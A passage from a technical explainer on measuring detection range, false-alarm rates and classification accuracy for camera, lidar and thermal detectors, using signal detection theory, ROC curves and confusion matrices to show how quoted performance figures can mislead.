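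The detector's reported accuracy of up to 99.6% at distances up to 5 kilometres holds only at the distances in its training data, which were half a kilometre apart. The results don't show how it would perform on a vehicle between those distances, such as at 2.25 kilometres. A buyer could easily misread the claim as covering every distance up to 5 kilometres.

### What a score at each distance includes

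Driving systems have to handle objects at every distance, and their makers now publish some results that way. NVIDIA tested its network on 1,253 recorded drives, using six cameras. For the five main classes (cars, people, riders, buses and heavy trucks), *Foundation4D* gives these scores:

| Distance from the car | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Up to 64 m | 52.2% |
| Up to 108 m | 40.4% |
| 108 to 200 m | 11.2% |

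The last figure, 11%, is a mean average precision, which combines missed objects, false detections and wrong labels into one number, so it is not the share of distant objects that the network noticed. In this test the score also depends on position, because a detection counted only if its centre was close enough to the object's true centre. The researchers averaged the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. If the network correctly identified a truck 150 metres away but placed it 5 metres too far back, the detection counted as false at all four limits and the truck counted as missed.

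Such errors are likely at long range because cameras don't measure distance directly. The network's estimates of the distance to each point in the picture were off by about 8% on average, which would be 12 metres at a range of 150 metres. The network estimates object positions separately, so those errors may differ, but a large part of the drop could still come from misjudged distance rather than failures to detect or classify objects. The published scores can't be used to separate these causes.

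The scores have another weakness as support for a braking claim. The network processes about two seconds of video at once, so its output for one moment can draw on later frames, which a car would not have when it needs to brake.

A roadside lidar test separates the errors better. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, mounted four laser scanners in turn beside a straight road while a car, an SUV, an electric bike and a bicycle went past. The scanners had between 16 and 128 beams. The researchers trained two detectors for each scanner and reported three measures: how often the detector placed a box within two metres of the target, how well the box overlapped it, and how far off its centre was. These are the results for the ordinary car with one of the detectors, CenterPoint:

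| Scanner | Found at 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 beams | 89% | 17% | no data | no data |
| 32 beams | 87% | 79% | 67% | no data |
| 80 beams | 88% | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| 128 beams | 90% | 90% | 100% | 99% |

With 32 beams, the detector found the car in 67% of frames at 40 to 60 metres, but its boxes overlapped the car by only 41% on average and were almost a metre off. Within 20 metres, the overlap was 83% and the error was 12 centimetres. A single combined score would not have shown how much of the decline came from poor positioning.

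These percentages exclude the frames in which the detector was most likely to fail. Cui and colleagues removed every frame in which fewer than 40 laser points landed on the target, a sensible rule for labelling because they couldn't mark the target's true position reliably in those frames. This left 1,145 frames from the 16-beam scanner and 3,770 from the 128-beam scanner. "No data" in the table means that no usable results remained.

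With the 128-beam scanner, CenterPoint found the bicycle in 100% of the frames at 60 to 80 metres, but Cui and colleagues do not recommend any of their scanners for bicycles at that distance. They required at least 70% of the original frames to have 40 points on the target, and an average overlap of at least 70%. The 128-beam scanner met the overlap requirement, so it must have failed the requirement for points. The 100% therefore excludes more than 30% of the original frames. If the detector would have missed the bicycle in all of those, the true figure is below 70%.

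The test also doesn't measure false alarms. Each scanner recorded only eight passes for the main comparison, so the training and test frames probably came from the same passes, which would have made the detectors' task easier still.

The physics of the sensor was still a useful guide. The 80-beam scanner did almost as well as the 128-beam one because both have 77 beams pointing below the horizon, where the road is. Cui and colleagues calculated how many beams should cross each target and found that higher counts were associated with better overlap and smaller position errors. They found no significant link between beam count and how often the detector found the target, partly because the better scanners already found nearly everything in the remaining frames.

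### Perception Characteristics Distance

A score for a band of distances doesn't give a maximum range. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose a way to calculate one that also takes account of how much a detector's output fluctuates. They recorded a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a test track in Virginia, at distances from about 4 to 250 metres, in clear daylight and in artificial rain by day and night. The calculation has five steps:

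1. In each image, keep only the box labelled "car" (or "person", for the dummy) with the highest confidence score. Multiply the score by how well the box overlaps the one a researcher drew by hand. A confidence of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.75 give 0.6.
2. Plot these values against distance and fit a smooth curve through them, which gives the average at each distance.
3. Find the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes markedly, and calculate the standard deviation between each pair of these points.
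4. Assume that the values at each distance follow a normal distribution, and calculate the probability that a value exceeds a chosen quality threshold.
5. Take the greatest distance at which that probability is above a second chosen threshold. This is the Perception Characteristics Distance, or PCD.

Suppose average quality is 0.62 at 60 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and falls to 0.5 at 85 metres. The probability of exceeding a quality threshold of 0.5 is then about 84% at 60 metres and 50% at 85 metres. A tester who requires a 50% probability would report a PCD of 85 metres, while one who requires 84% would report 60 metres.

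When the required probability is 50%, the scatter has no effect on the PCD. A normal distribution has half its values above the average, so the PCD is the point where the average curve crosses the quality threshold, however much the individual values vary. Jiang and colleagues use 50% in one of their main illustrations. A tester who wants the PCD to penalise an unstable detector has to require a higher probability.

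To compare detectors, Jiang and colleagues average the PCD over many pairs of thresholds. Among five networks that outline objects, the best reached 107 metres for the car in clear daylight and the worst reached 37. For the dummy pedestrian in the same conditions, the best reached only 24 metres. Ranking detectors by average PCD sometimes gave a different order from ranking them by average precision. On a rainy night, the detector DyHead had higher average precision for the car than GLIP, but GLIP had an average PCD of 37 metres against DyHead's 22 because its values were higher and steadier. All of these networks were general-purpose, with no extra training for the track.

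The emphasis on steadiness is valuable because an ordinary average over frames would not show unstable output like that of Uber's software in Tempe. However, the PCD is the greatest distance at which the detector passes, so it does not guarantee steady performance at every closer distance. A detector that failed between 40 and 50 metres and recovered beyond that could still have a PCD of 85 metres.

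The PCD mainly measures how stably, confidently and accurately a network places a box on an object known to be there. It measures detection only partly, because the calculation discards every box except the best one. A detector that reported ten other pedestrians in the same image would get the same score. The PCD measures discrimination even less. The label has to be "car" or "person", but the track had no deer, bollards or roadside signs that a detector could mistake for a person, so a network that labelled every upright object "person" could have an excellent PCD.

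The PCD also depends on the scale of the confidence scores, which differs between networks. If a supplier replaced every score with its square root, 0.49 would become 0.7 and the PCD would increase. But if the supplier also replaced the decision threshold with its square root, the system would report the same objects as before.

Jiang and colleagues suggest low thresholds for emergency braking because missing a pedestrian is so serious. This gives a longer detection distance, but the method can't show how many needless stops the lower threshold would cause.

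### From an estimate to a measured curve

The human-observer models are still useful before a system exists. At 120 metres, where the example car needs a correct label, the camera puts about 39 pixels on the target, but the software rule requires at least 50 even for detection. Recognition under that rule would need a lens of about 25 millimetres, close to the 22 millimetres that Johnson's criteria gave for 90% success. A designer could reasonably build a prototype with a lens of 22 to 25 millimetres.

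The optical half of the models can also rule out some claims. If a person and a post produce the same four pixel values at 375 metres, no software can use that image to tell them apart, though it might with a series of images if the person moves. The human half can't set a firm limit, because software may do better than people on some thermal images and worse on distant faces.

Passing these checks does not show that a system works. With the same thermal camera, a network scored near-perfectly at 5 kilometres after training on one set of images and poorly at 3 kilometres after training on another. No calculation from the lens and pixels would have predicted the difference. To support a range claim, a supplier has to run the finished system at a fixed threshold and plot how often it reports a real object, and how often it also labels that object correctly, at each distance. The test should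 include some distances missing from the training data, and the supplier must count frames in which the target is faint or tiny. After retraining the network, the supplier needs to repeat the measurements, even if the camera is the same.

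## Measuring detection together with its false alarms

A plot of detection rate against distance means little without the number of false alarms from the same test, since a program that flags every pixel detects 100% of targets at any distance.

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained 14 networks to find small targets in thermal images. One of them, SeRankDet, found 92.6% of the targets when its training and test images came from the same collection. When it was trained on a different collection, it found 94.3%, the highest rate of any network on that test. But the area it wrongly marked as target grew fifteenfold, from 45 pixels per million to 678. Anyone who saw only the detection rates would conclude that training on the different collection had helped.

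### Two overlapping sets of scores

Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well a system can tell targets from everything else and how readily it reports a target. Engineers were using this kind of analysis to evaluate radar in the 1950s, and psychologists apply it to human observers.

Suppose a tester collects the score that the example camera's software gave each candidate it considered, then plots one histogram for the people and another for the fence posts, bushes and shadows. People score higher on average, but the histograms overlap because a crouching gardener can score lower than an upright post. For any threshold, the hit rate is the share of people who score above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other candidates that do.

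In the simplest version of the theory, both histograms are bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width. The sensitivity, *d′* or "d-prime", is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. A tester can calculate it from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A hit rate of 90% gives 1.28 and a false-alarm rate of 4.3% gives −1.72, so *d′* is 3. If *d′* is zero, the two curves coincide, so the scores cannot tell the two cases apart.

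The formula would help to interpret the 1995 experiments, in which soldiers reacted to any stimulus and civilians waited until they were certain. Suppose the soldiers report 90% of the targets and also report a target in 24% of empty scenes, while the civilians report 76% and 10%. Then *d′* would be 2 for both groups, meaning that they can tell targets from background equally well and differ only in their threshold, which psychologists call the criterion.

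To draw a ROC curve, the tester lowers the threshold step by step and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The curve starts at zero on both axes, where the system reports nothing, and ends at 100% on both, where it reports everything. A system that only guesses follows the diagonal between these two points. The area under the curve, a common summary, is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen person a higher score than a randomly chosen candidate that isn't a person.

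The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score with its square root would lengthen a Perception Characteristics Distance but leave the ROC curve unchanged.

### The same 90% at three distances

As the gardener walks away, her scores fall towards those of the posts and *d′* shrinks. The table uses invented *d′* values of 3 when she is near, 2 at a middle distance and 1 when she is far away. Posts, bushes and shadows are assumed to score about the same at every distance.

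| Distance | *d′* | False alarms if detection stays at 90% | Detection if false alarms stay at 4.3% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 4.3% | 90% | 0.98 |
| Middle | 2 | 24% | 61% | 0.92 |
| Far | 1 | 61% | 24% | 0.76 |

To detect 90% of people, a system has to set its threshold 1.28 standard deviations below their average score. When *d′* is 3, that threshold is 1.72 standard deviations above the average score of the other candidates, and 4.3% of them pass. When *d′* is 1, the threshold is below the other candidates' average, and 61% of them pass.

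A supplier could truthfully print "90% detection" beside any of the three distances, and the buyer would learn of the difference only from the false alarms.

Most software applies one threshold to the whole picture. If the supplier lowers it far enough to catch 90% of distant people, the software will also report 61% of the nearby posts, nearly all of which a higher threshold would have rejected. A fixed camera overlooking flat ground could use the lower threshold only near the top of the picture, where distant objects appear. That would spare the guard the nearby false alarms but not the distant ones.

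A single curve for all distances would average these cases. *Definitions and Performance Measures* recommends many curves for a single test, covering different ranges, times of day, levels of clutter and types of target.

### Counting the chances for a false alarm

A statement such as "4.3% of candidates" requires a list of candidates. Planted confusers provide one, but an ordinary scene doesn't.

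One workaround in the same chapter is to divide the picture into tiles the size of an average target and treat each tile as one chance for a false alarm. Suppose the software raises one false alarm in every 100 frames of a million pixels each. If a nearby person covers 5,000 pixels, a frame holds 200 tiles and the false-alarm probability per tile is 1 in 20,000. If a distant person covers 50 pixels, a frame holds 20,000 tiles and the probability is 1 in 2 million. By this measure the system seems 100 times better at rejecting clutter in the second case, though the guard receives the same alarms. The chapter adds that tiles make little sense in a view towards the horizon, with trees and sky.

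Medical researchers have the same difficulty, because a doctor searching a chest X-ray can mark any number of spots. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* explains that an ordinary ROC curve covers only a yes-or-no answer for the whole case. Researchers therefore plot a free-response curve. Its vertical axis shows the share of real targets found, and its horizontal axis shows the average number of false marks per case, which has no upper limit. For a camera, the horizontal axis can show false alarms per frame, per hour or per square kilometre, so nobody has to count the places where the system could have raised a false alarm but didn't.

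Son, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, tested several ways of finding small drones in thermal video. The simplest, frame differencing, compares each frame with the eight before it and looks for the largest change. Their main network learned from labels that indicated only whether a frame contained a drone, not where. YOLO26s, a standard detector, learned from boxes drawn around the drones.

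| Method | Strongest response is within 16 pixels of the drone | Detection at 0.5 false alarms per frame | Detection at 0.1 false alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame differencing | 55% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Network trained without locations | 57% | 48% | 34% |
| YOLO26s | 72% | 69% | 61% |

Frame differencing found almost nothing once the researchers limited false alarms, though it did as well as the main network in the first column of results, which uses only frames known to contain a drone. In more than half of those frames, the largest change in the picture is at the drone. But background changes are often just as large, including in frames with no drone, so no single threshold keeps the drones and rejects the rest.

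### What the unit hides

Half a false alarm per frame may sound tolerable. At 25 frames per second, it comes to 45,000 an hour.

That figure assumes that every frame counts separately. In video, as *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out, a single rock could produce 30 false alarms per second, and the tester has to decide whether to record 30 or one. Suppose the example camera watches an empty field of 0.02 square kilometres for ten hours at 10 frames per second. On 12 occasions, the software mistakes a moving branch for a person for 30 seconds. The tester can report that night in several ways:

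| How the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Every false report, per frame | 0.01 |
| Every false report, per hour | 360 |
| Each occasion once, per hour | 1.2 |
| Each occasion once, per square kilometre per night | 600 |

All four figures are correct. If the software alerts a guard once per occasion, 1.2 an hour is the figure that matters to the guard. For a car that might brake on any single frame, the 360 could matter more. A count per square kilometre suits an aircraft searching from above, but not a camera that faces the horizon, because nobody can say how much ground it covers. For that camera, engineers count false alarms per square degree of view.

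Very low rates per area are also hard to check. According to the chapter, verifying a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would require ground truth for an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

Research on small thermal targets uses one symbol, *F*a, for two quantities. *Understand Before Detect* (2026) defines it as the share of all pixels that belong to false detections, while *Temporal-Emerged Prompting for Segment Anything in Multiframe Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) defines it as the number of false detections per frame. The share of pixels depends on the size of each false alarm as well as the number of alarms. For pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, 95 false pixels per million is about six per picture. That could mean a six-pixel false alarm in every picture or a 60-pixel one in every tenth picture, and the guard would get ten times as many alarms in the first case.

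A single paper can mix up the two meanings. *Learning Dynamic Local Context Representations for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *F*a as false detections per image and lists a value of 13.38 for a network called DNANet. By that definition, DNANet reported about 13 nonexistent objects per image on average. But Pang and colleagues measured 13.85 false pixels per million for the same network on the same set of images, so the 13.38 is probably a count of pixels too.

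### When a near miss counts as a false alarm

A false alarm is a report that matches no real target, so the rule for matching reports to targets affects both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Many tests on small thermal targets accept a report only if its centre is within three pixels of the target's centre. If the software marks a real drone but places the centre four pixels away, the tester records a missed drone and a false alarm.

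Pang and colleagues consider this too strict. They first accept any report whose overlap with a target is more than half of the total area the two cover, then apply the three-pixel rule to the rest. For the same output from a network called ACM, the new rule raised the detection rate from 79.8% to 83.5% and lowered the false-alarm area from 95 pixels per million to 61. The network with the highest detection rate also changed, from MSHNet to MTU-Net, though the two were less than half a percentage point apart under either rule.

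Son and colleagues found a larger reversal when they tried finer and coarser output grids for their network. The strongest response was within 16 pixels of the drone in 62% of frames with the coarser grid and 59% with the finer one. It was within 8 pixels in 47% of frames with the coarser grid and 52% with the finer one. Half of the drones in their main test were at most about 15 pixels from corner to corner, so a response 16 pixels away could fall completely outside the drone's outline.

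The rule should be as strict as the action that follows a report requires. If the report is only used to point a zoom lens at part of the sky, 16 pixels may be close enough. A laser rangefinder aimed 16 pixels to one side would miss the object and measure the distance to the clouds instead.

A rule also has to cover groups. If two people stand close together and the software marks a point between them, a strict tester could record two misses and a false alarm. *Definitions and Performance Measures* suggests scoring this less strictly when the system only crops part of the picture for an operator, who would see both people anyway. The rule can include a "don't care" class for objects that should have no effect on the score, such as a calibration board.

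### Equal areas, unequal performance

The area under a ROC curve gives the same weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, but most safety systems can use only the lowest part of that range. Two invented systems, both with an area of 0.92, show the effect. In System A, the scores for people and for other objects follow bell curves of equal width, with a *d′* of 2. In System B, the scores for people are spread twice as widely as the scores for other objects, because some people are conspicuous and others are barely visible.

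| False-alarm rate | Detection, System A | Detection, System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 51% |
| 10% | 76% | 83% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, System B detects more than three times as many people as System A. System A makes up the lost area under the curve at false-alarm rates too high for a security camera.

*Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that people's internal responses often vary more when a target is present than when it is absent. A *d′* calculated at one threshold may then be wrong at another.

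*Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) compares real systems that check whether two samples, such as voice recordings, come from the same person. Two voice systems had areas under the ROC curve of 0.975 and almost exactly 1. At a false-match rate of one in 1,000, the first accepted 45% of genuine pairs and the second 95%. Rates above one in 1,000 take up 99.9% of the width of the ROC plot, so performance at the low rates that matter here barely affects the area.

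The choice of measure can even change which system looks better. Of two face-recognition systems, FaceNet had the larger area, but ArcFace accepted more genuine pairs at one false match in 1,000 (92.2% versus 91.4%). This gap is small, and it could look more certain than it is because the same people appear in many of the pairs. The difference between the voice systems is much stronger evidence.

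*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) notes that a single operating point doesn't determine the area under the ROC curve either. If a system detects 80% of targets at a 25% false-alarm rate, the area could be from 0.60 to 0.95, depending on the rest of the curve. A buyer therefore needs to know the detection rate at a false-alarm rate that is acceptable at the site. ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for testing biometric systems, already calls for error rates at stated operating points.

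### Fixing the threshold before the test

A tester with a finished curve can find the point where false alarms equal some target and read off the detection rate. *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection* (2026) calls such a reading a retrospective diagnostic rather than a deployable threshold. Finding the point requires the correct answers for the test data, and a camera in a field has no such answers for what it records.

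Son and colleagues make clear that the 48% they report at 0.5 false alarms per frame is a reading of this kind. They also tried setting a threshold in advance, choosing one that about 5% of 1,153 drone-free frames from 15 recordings exceeded. On new scenes, 634 of 1,920 drone-free frames (33%) exceeded it. A supplier who had promised a 5% rate based on the first recordings would have understated it by a factor of more than six.

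The supplier should therefore fix the threshold before the test. If a guard can check two alerts an hour, the supplier should use separate recordings to find a threshold that gives no more than two an hour, record it, and run the test without changing it. The test then gives one detection rate and one false-alarm rate at each distance. If the false-alarm rate comes out at five an hour, the supplier should report that rate rather than pick a more favourable point from the curve afterwards. The full curve is still worth publishing, because another site may need a different balance between detections and false alarms.

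### When almost nothing is real

A false-alarm rate of 4.3% may sound low, but whether anyone can use the alerts depends on how rare the real targets are. Suppose that only one candidate in 10,000 is a person, and that the system detects 90% of people. Among 10,000 candidates there will be, on average:

- 0.9 true alerts (90% of 1)
- 430 false alerts (4.3% of 9,999)

About two alerts in 1,000 are true. At the far distance in the earlier example, where 61% of the other candidates pass the threshold, about one alert in 6,800 is true, which is barely better than picking candidates at random.

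If the false-alarm rate is 0.01%, the same 10,000 candidates produce about one false alert, and 47% of alerts are true. Combining that rate with 90% detection requires a *d′* of 5, and such a system is much harder to build. A system with a *d′* of 3 can still reach 0.01% if its threshold is raised, but detection then falls to 24% and only about 19% of alerts are true.

ROC curves don't show this effect, because each axis is a percentage of one group and doesn't change with the size of the other. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the area under the curve for this reason in applications that must limit the share of false reports. A test with equal numbers of people and other objects is especially misleading. With 90% detection and 4.3% false alarms, 95% of the alerts in such a test would be true, compared with 0.2% in the field.

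Some researchers instead use a precision-recall curve, which plots the share of reports that are true (precision) against the share of targets found (recall). In Ahmed and Imtiaz's comparison, the weakest system, an iris matcher, had an area of 0.825 under its ROC curve but 0.468 under its precision-recall curve. The second area depends on the test's ratio of about 61 false pairs to every genuine one, and would be far lower at a site with 10,000 posts and shadows for every person.

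Designers often try to reduce false alerts by requiring several reports in a row. This works better against random noise than against objects that resemble people. A post looks much the same from one frame to the next, so software that mistakes it for a person once will probably do so again. If each look were independent, a post with a 4.3% chance of being mistaken for a person once would be mistaken three times in a row only 0.008% of the time. The chance of detecting a real person would also fall, from 90% with one look to 73% when three in a row are required.

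A system that raises 430 false alerts for every real person can be acceptable if each alert only switches on a floodlight, but a guard sent out each time would probably stop responding long before the real person arrived.

### A curve for one test

A ROC curve describes performance on a particular set of test images, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that it doesn't predict performance on images of a different kind. The chapter also questions whether moving one threshold shows what a design can do at the extremes, because an engineer who needed an extremely low false-alarm rate would change the algorithm as well as the threshold.

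Both criticisms are sound. Son and colleagues trained a network on one collection of drone videos and tested it on another. It detected 16% of the drones at 0.5 false alarms per frame, compared with 64% for a network trained on the second collection. A buyer with only the curve from the first collection would have had no warning of the low detection rate on the second.

But a detection rate quoted alone depends on the test images as much as a curve does, and it also leaves out false alarms. A curve is still useful for comparing two systems on the same images and for ruling some systems out. If a system can't reach the required balance between detections and false alarms on images its supplier chose, it probably won't in a busy car park.

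The false-alarm half of the measurement is also relatively easy to repeat at the site. The buyer can leave the system running there at the agreed threshold and check each alert. No one has to walk at measured distances, and the count includes false alarms caused by the site's own bushes, headlights and weather. The system has to run long enough to cover these conditions, since a quiet week in June gives little idea of how many false alarms to expect on a windy night in November.

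Adjusting the threshold afterwards can bring false alarms to an acceptable level, but it can't restore a lost ability to tell targets from background. With its original threshold, the transferred drone network detected 2% of the drones in the second collection and raised 0.013 false alarms per frame. After the researchers recalibrated it on empty frames from that collection, it detected 13% and raised 0.203 false alarms per frame. The trade-off between detections and false alarms was still poor, and the buyer would still need to measure detection again with real targets at known distances.

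## Measuring whether detected objects are told apart correctly

To measure whether a system tells detected objects apart correctly, a tester compares the system's label for each detection with what was really there and records the results in a confusion matrix. The detection rate and false-alarm rate describe how well the system finds things, but they don't show whether something it labels "person" is a person or a deer.

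Suppose a tester shows the example camera 50 people, 50 animals and 40 planted confusers (fence posts and bushes), all at one distance and with a fixed threshold. The numbers are invented.

| What was there | Reported as person | Reported as animal | Not a target (no report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (50) | 34 | 11 | 5 |
| Animal (50) | 19 | 26 | 5 |
| Not a target (40) | 8 | 2 | 30 |

The system detected 90 of the 100 real objects and put 60 of them in the right class. The right-hand column shows that it missed ten objects, and the bottom row shows that it raised ten false alarms. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that a matrix without that row and column covers only the classification of objects already known to be targets. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) builds its matrix only from detections within two metres of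 a real object, so it shows which road users a driving system mixes up, but not how many it missed.

Any single accuracy figure also depends on the mix of objects in the test. The example system correctly classified 76% of the people it detected but only 58% of the animals. Its overall accuracy was 67% because it detected equal numbers of each. With nine detected people for every detected animal, the same system would score 74%. Publishing the whole confusion matrix lets buyers recalculate the figure for the mix at their own site.

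A compound matrix records the same test at several levels of detail. Here the tester has split the people into adults and children, and the animals into deer and dogs.

| What was there | Adult | Child | Deer | Dog | Not a target (no report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (25) | 15 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Child (25) | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Deer (25) | 7 | 2 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Dog (25) | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
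| Not a target (40) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

The system detected 90% of the objects, recognised 60% (person or animal) and identified 43% (the exact type). A child reported as an adult counts as correct for recognition and wrong for identification. Some systems use a separate network for each level, and their outputs can conflict. The recognition network could report "animal" while the identification network reports "child", so the tester has to decide beforehand which output counts.

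### Accuracy among detections and end-to-end probability

The 60 correct answers give two different percentages. They are 67% of the 90 objects the system detected, and 60% of the 100 that were there. The second figure is the end-to-end probability:

end-to-end probability = probability of detection × accuracy among detected objects

Suppose the supplier now raises the threshold.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
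|---|---|---|
| Objects present | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 90 | 60 |
| Correctly classed | 60 | 51 |
| Accuracy among detected objects | 67% | 85% |
| End-to-end probability | 60% | 51% |

The system has lost 30 detections, 21 of which had the wrong label. These were mostly small, faint or half-hidden objects, which are hard to classify as well as hard to find. The remaining objects are easier to classify, so accuracy rises by 18 points although the network is no better at telling people from animals. A seller can truthfully claim that the system "correctly classifies 85% of detected objects", even though it correctly reports nine fewer objects in every hundred than before.

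Distance has the same effect as a higher threshold. If the system detects 95 of 100 nearby objects and correctly classifies 81, its accuracy among detections is 85%. If it detects only 20 of 100 distant objects and correctly classifies 17, that accuracy is still 85%, but the end-to-end probability has fallen from 81% to 17%. A claim of "85% recognition accuracy at all ranges" would be true in both cases but would not show this drop.

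*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) reports both kinds of figure for a number-plate reader. The system read 41 of 114 plates perfectly, or 36.0%. Those 41 plates were 40.6% of the 101 it had located correctly. The gap between the percentages is small because the system located most of the plates.

Some systems discard difficult objects before they reach the classifier. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a traffic-sign reader in which one network finds signs of any kind and another sorts them into 41 types. The software drops very small detections before the second step because their images are too poor to classify. This is sensible, but the classifier's accuracy then excludes the most distant signs.

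Accuracy among detections helps an engineer decide whether to improve detection or discrimination. The safety decision depends on the end-to-end probability, because a pedestrian the system never detected is in as much danger as one it misidentified. A guard who receives an alert needs the precision, which is the share of "person" reports that are really people. In the first matrix, the precision is 34 out of 61, or 56%. The other reports were 19 animals and eight posts or bushes.

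### Confusers, "other" and unfamiliar objects

The confuser rejection rate is the share of confusers that a system does not report as a target. In the first matrix it is 30 out of 40, or 75%. If the guard is interested only in people, the 50 animals are confusers too. The system reported 27 of these 90 objects as people, so the rate becomes 70%.

The rate also depends on which confusers the tester plants. A supplier who uses traffic cones will get a better result than one who uses scarecrows. *Definitions and Performance Measures* uses the term "bad actors" for confusers that cause an unusually large share of the mistakes about a particular target. One scarecrow by the gate could cause most of a site's false alarms, so a tester should give the result for each kind of confuser separately.

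Engineers also use confusers in training. Dumitru and Spînu trained a weapon detector partly on pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and bank cards not marked as weapons, so the training penalised the network for reporting these objects as weapons. In the test, 94.3% of its reports were correct and it found 90.2% of the weapons. These figures don't measure how often it correctly rejected wallets or phones. About four in five test pictures contained a weapon, so the share of correct reports would be far lower in a school corridor, where weapons are rare.

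Designers can add an "other" label at any level, such as "some other kind of tank", so that the system doesn't have to assign an unfamiliar object to one of its listed classes. Using this label is often right, but it creates one more way to choose a flattering figure. Suppose a system detects 90 of 100 objects from its listed classes, labels 40 of those 90 "other", and correctly names 45 of the remaining 50. Its accuracy is 90% over the objects it names, 50% over those it detects and 45% over all those present.

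A test of whether a system uses "other" properly has to include objects that are not on the list, and the tester needs a rule for scoring them. If the list covers only four military vehicles and the system reports a fifth kind as a target, that report could count as a correct detection or a false alarm. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes customers who supplied test targets from outside the agreed list and then complained that the system did not report them.

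Some newer detectors let the user type the list of objects to look for. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that list is short. They used 5,000 everyday photographs containing 80 labelled kinds of object and asked the detectors for only eight kinds at a time. Of every 100 objects whose names were not on the list, Grounding DINO-L reported 52 as one of the eight kinds, and LLMDet-L reported 58. In one picture, Grounding DINO-L reported a vase as a bowl.

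The researchers then used a separate network to suggest names for other things in each picture, and added those names to the text the detectors read. The detectors could still report only the eight kinds of object the user had asked for. Misreported objects fell from 52 to 10 for Grounding DINO-L and from 58 to 24 for LLMDet-L. In these detectors, the words on the list affect how the network processes the image, so when "vase" is left out, the software rates a vase as a closer match to "bowl". Adding names of things in the picture helped much more than adding the same number of names of absent things.

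The test kept detections with scores as low as 0.05, and a stricter threshold would probably remove many of the mistakes. But the short list also lowered Grounding DINO-L's average precision by 16.2 points, and LLMDet, which beat WeDetect with all 80 names, lost to it with eight. A guard who types only "person" therefore can't rely on a score that the supplier measured with a full list.

### Fewer alternatives, higher scores

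Removing difficult objects from a test raises the measured accuracy without improving the system. In the compound matrix, the system gave the exact type for 43 of the 90 objects it detected, or 48%. Suppose the supplier drops the children and dogs from the test and allows only the labels "adult" and "deer". If every "child" label becomes "adult" and every "dog" label becomes "deer", the system is right about 33 of the 46 adults and deer it detects, or 72%.

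Part of the increase comes from guessing, which succeeds more often with two labels than with four. The Army laboratory's correction for chance lowers 48% to 30% and 72% to 43%. The remaining 13-point gain comes from the easier comparison, which also raised scores when the Army's researchers removed three confusable vehicles from their set of 12.

A short list of alternatives is fair if the ones left out can't turn up where the system is used. A system for a fenced site with no dogs doesn't need to be tested on dogs. But children do turn up on roads, so a supplier who leaves them out of a test for road use should say so beside the score.

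### ROC curves for several classes

The usual ROC curve covers two groups, targets and everything else, so it shows two kinds of mistake. With three classes there are six kinds, such as reporting a person as a deer or a deer as a post, and with 12 classes there are 132. Testers can't plot them all on one chart, so they simplify in one of two ways.

One method is to draw an ROC curve for each class against all the others together. This can hide poor discrimination from a difficult class when easier classes are more common in the test. Suppose the area under the curve is 0.99 for telling people from posts, but only 0.70 for telling people from deer. If the test has nine posts for every deer, the area for people against everything else is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 0.96. With equal numbers of posts and deer, the area for the same software is about 0.85.

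The other way is to draw a curve for each pair of classes, so that the mix of objects doesn't affect the result. This takes three curves for three classes and 66 for 12. Testers often average the areas under the curves, which hides the weak pair again. If deer against posts also scores 0.99, the average of the three pairs is 0.89, even though the system can barely tell a person from a deer. For a safety claim, the tester should report the worst pair that matters to the decision.

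Neither kind of curve includes objects that the detector missed. A measure used in face recognition comes closer to including them. A system that checks faces against a watchlist has to determine whether a person is on the list and, if so, who they are. The detection-and-identification rate is the share of listed people whom the system reports under the right name with a score above the threshold. Testers plot it against the share of unlisted people whom the system wrongly matches to someone on the list.

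The US standards agency NIST reports the same information as two error rates, according to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026). The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for a listed person that do not return that person, and the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for an unlisted person that return a match. Studies differ on how to count cases where the system gives a listed person someone else's name. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) counts them as false positives, so its rates may not be comparable with NIST's.

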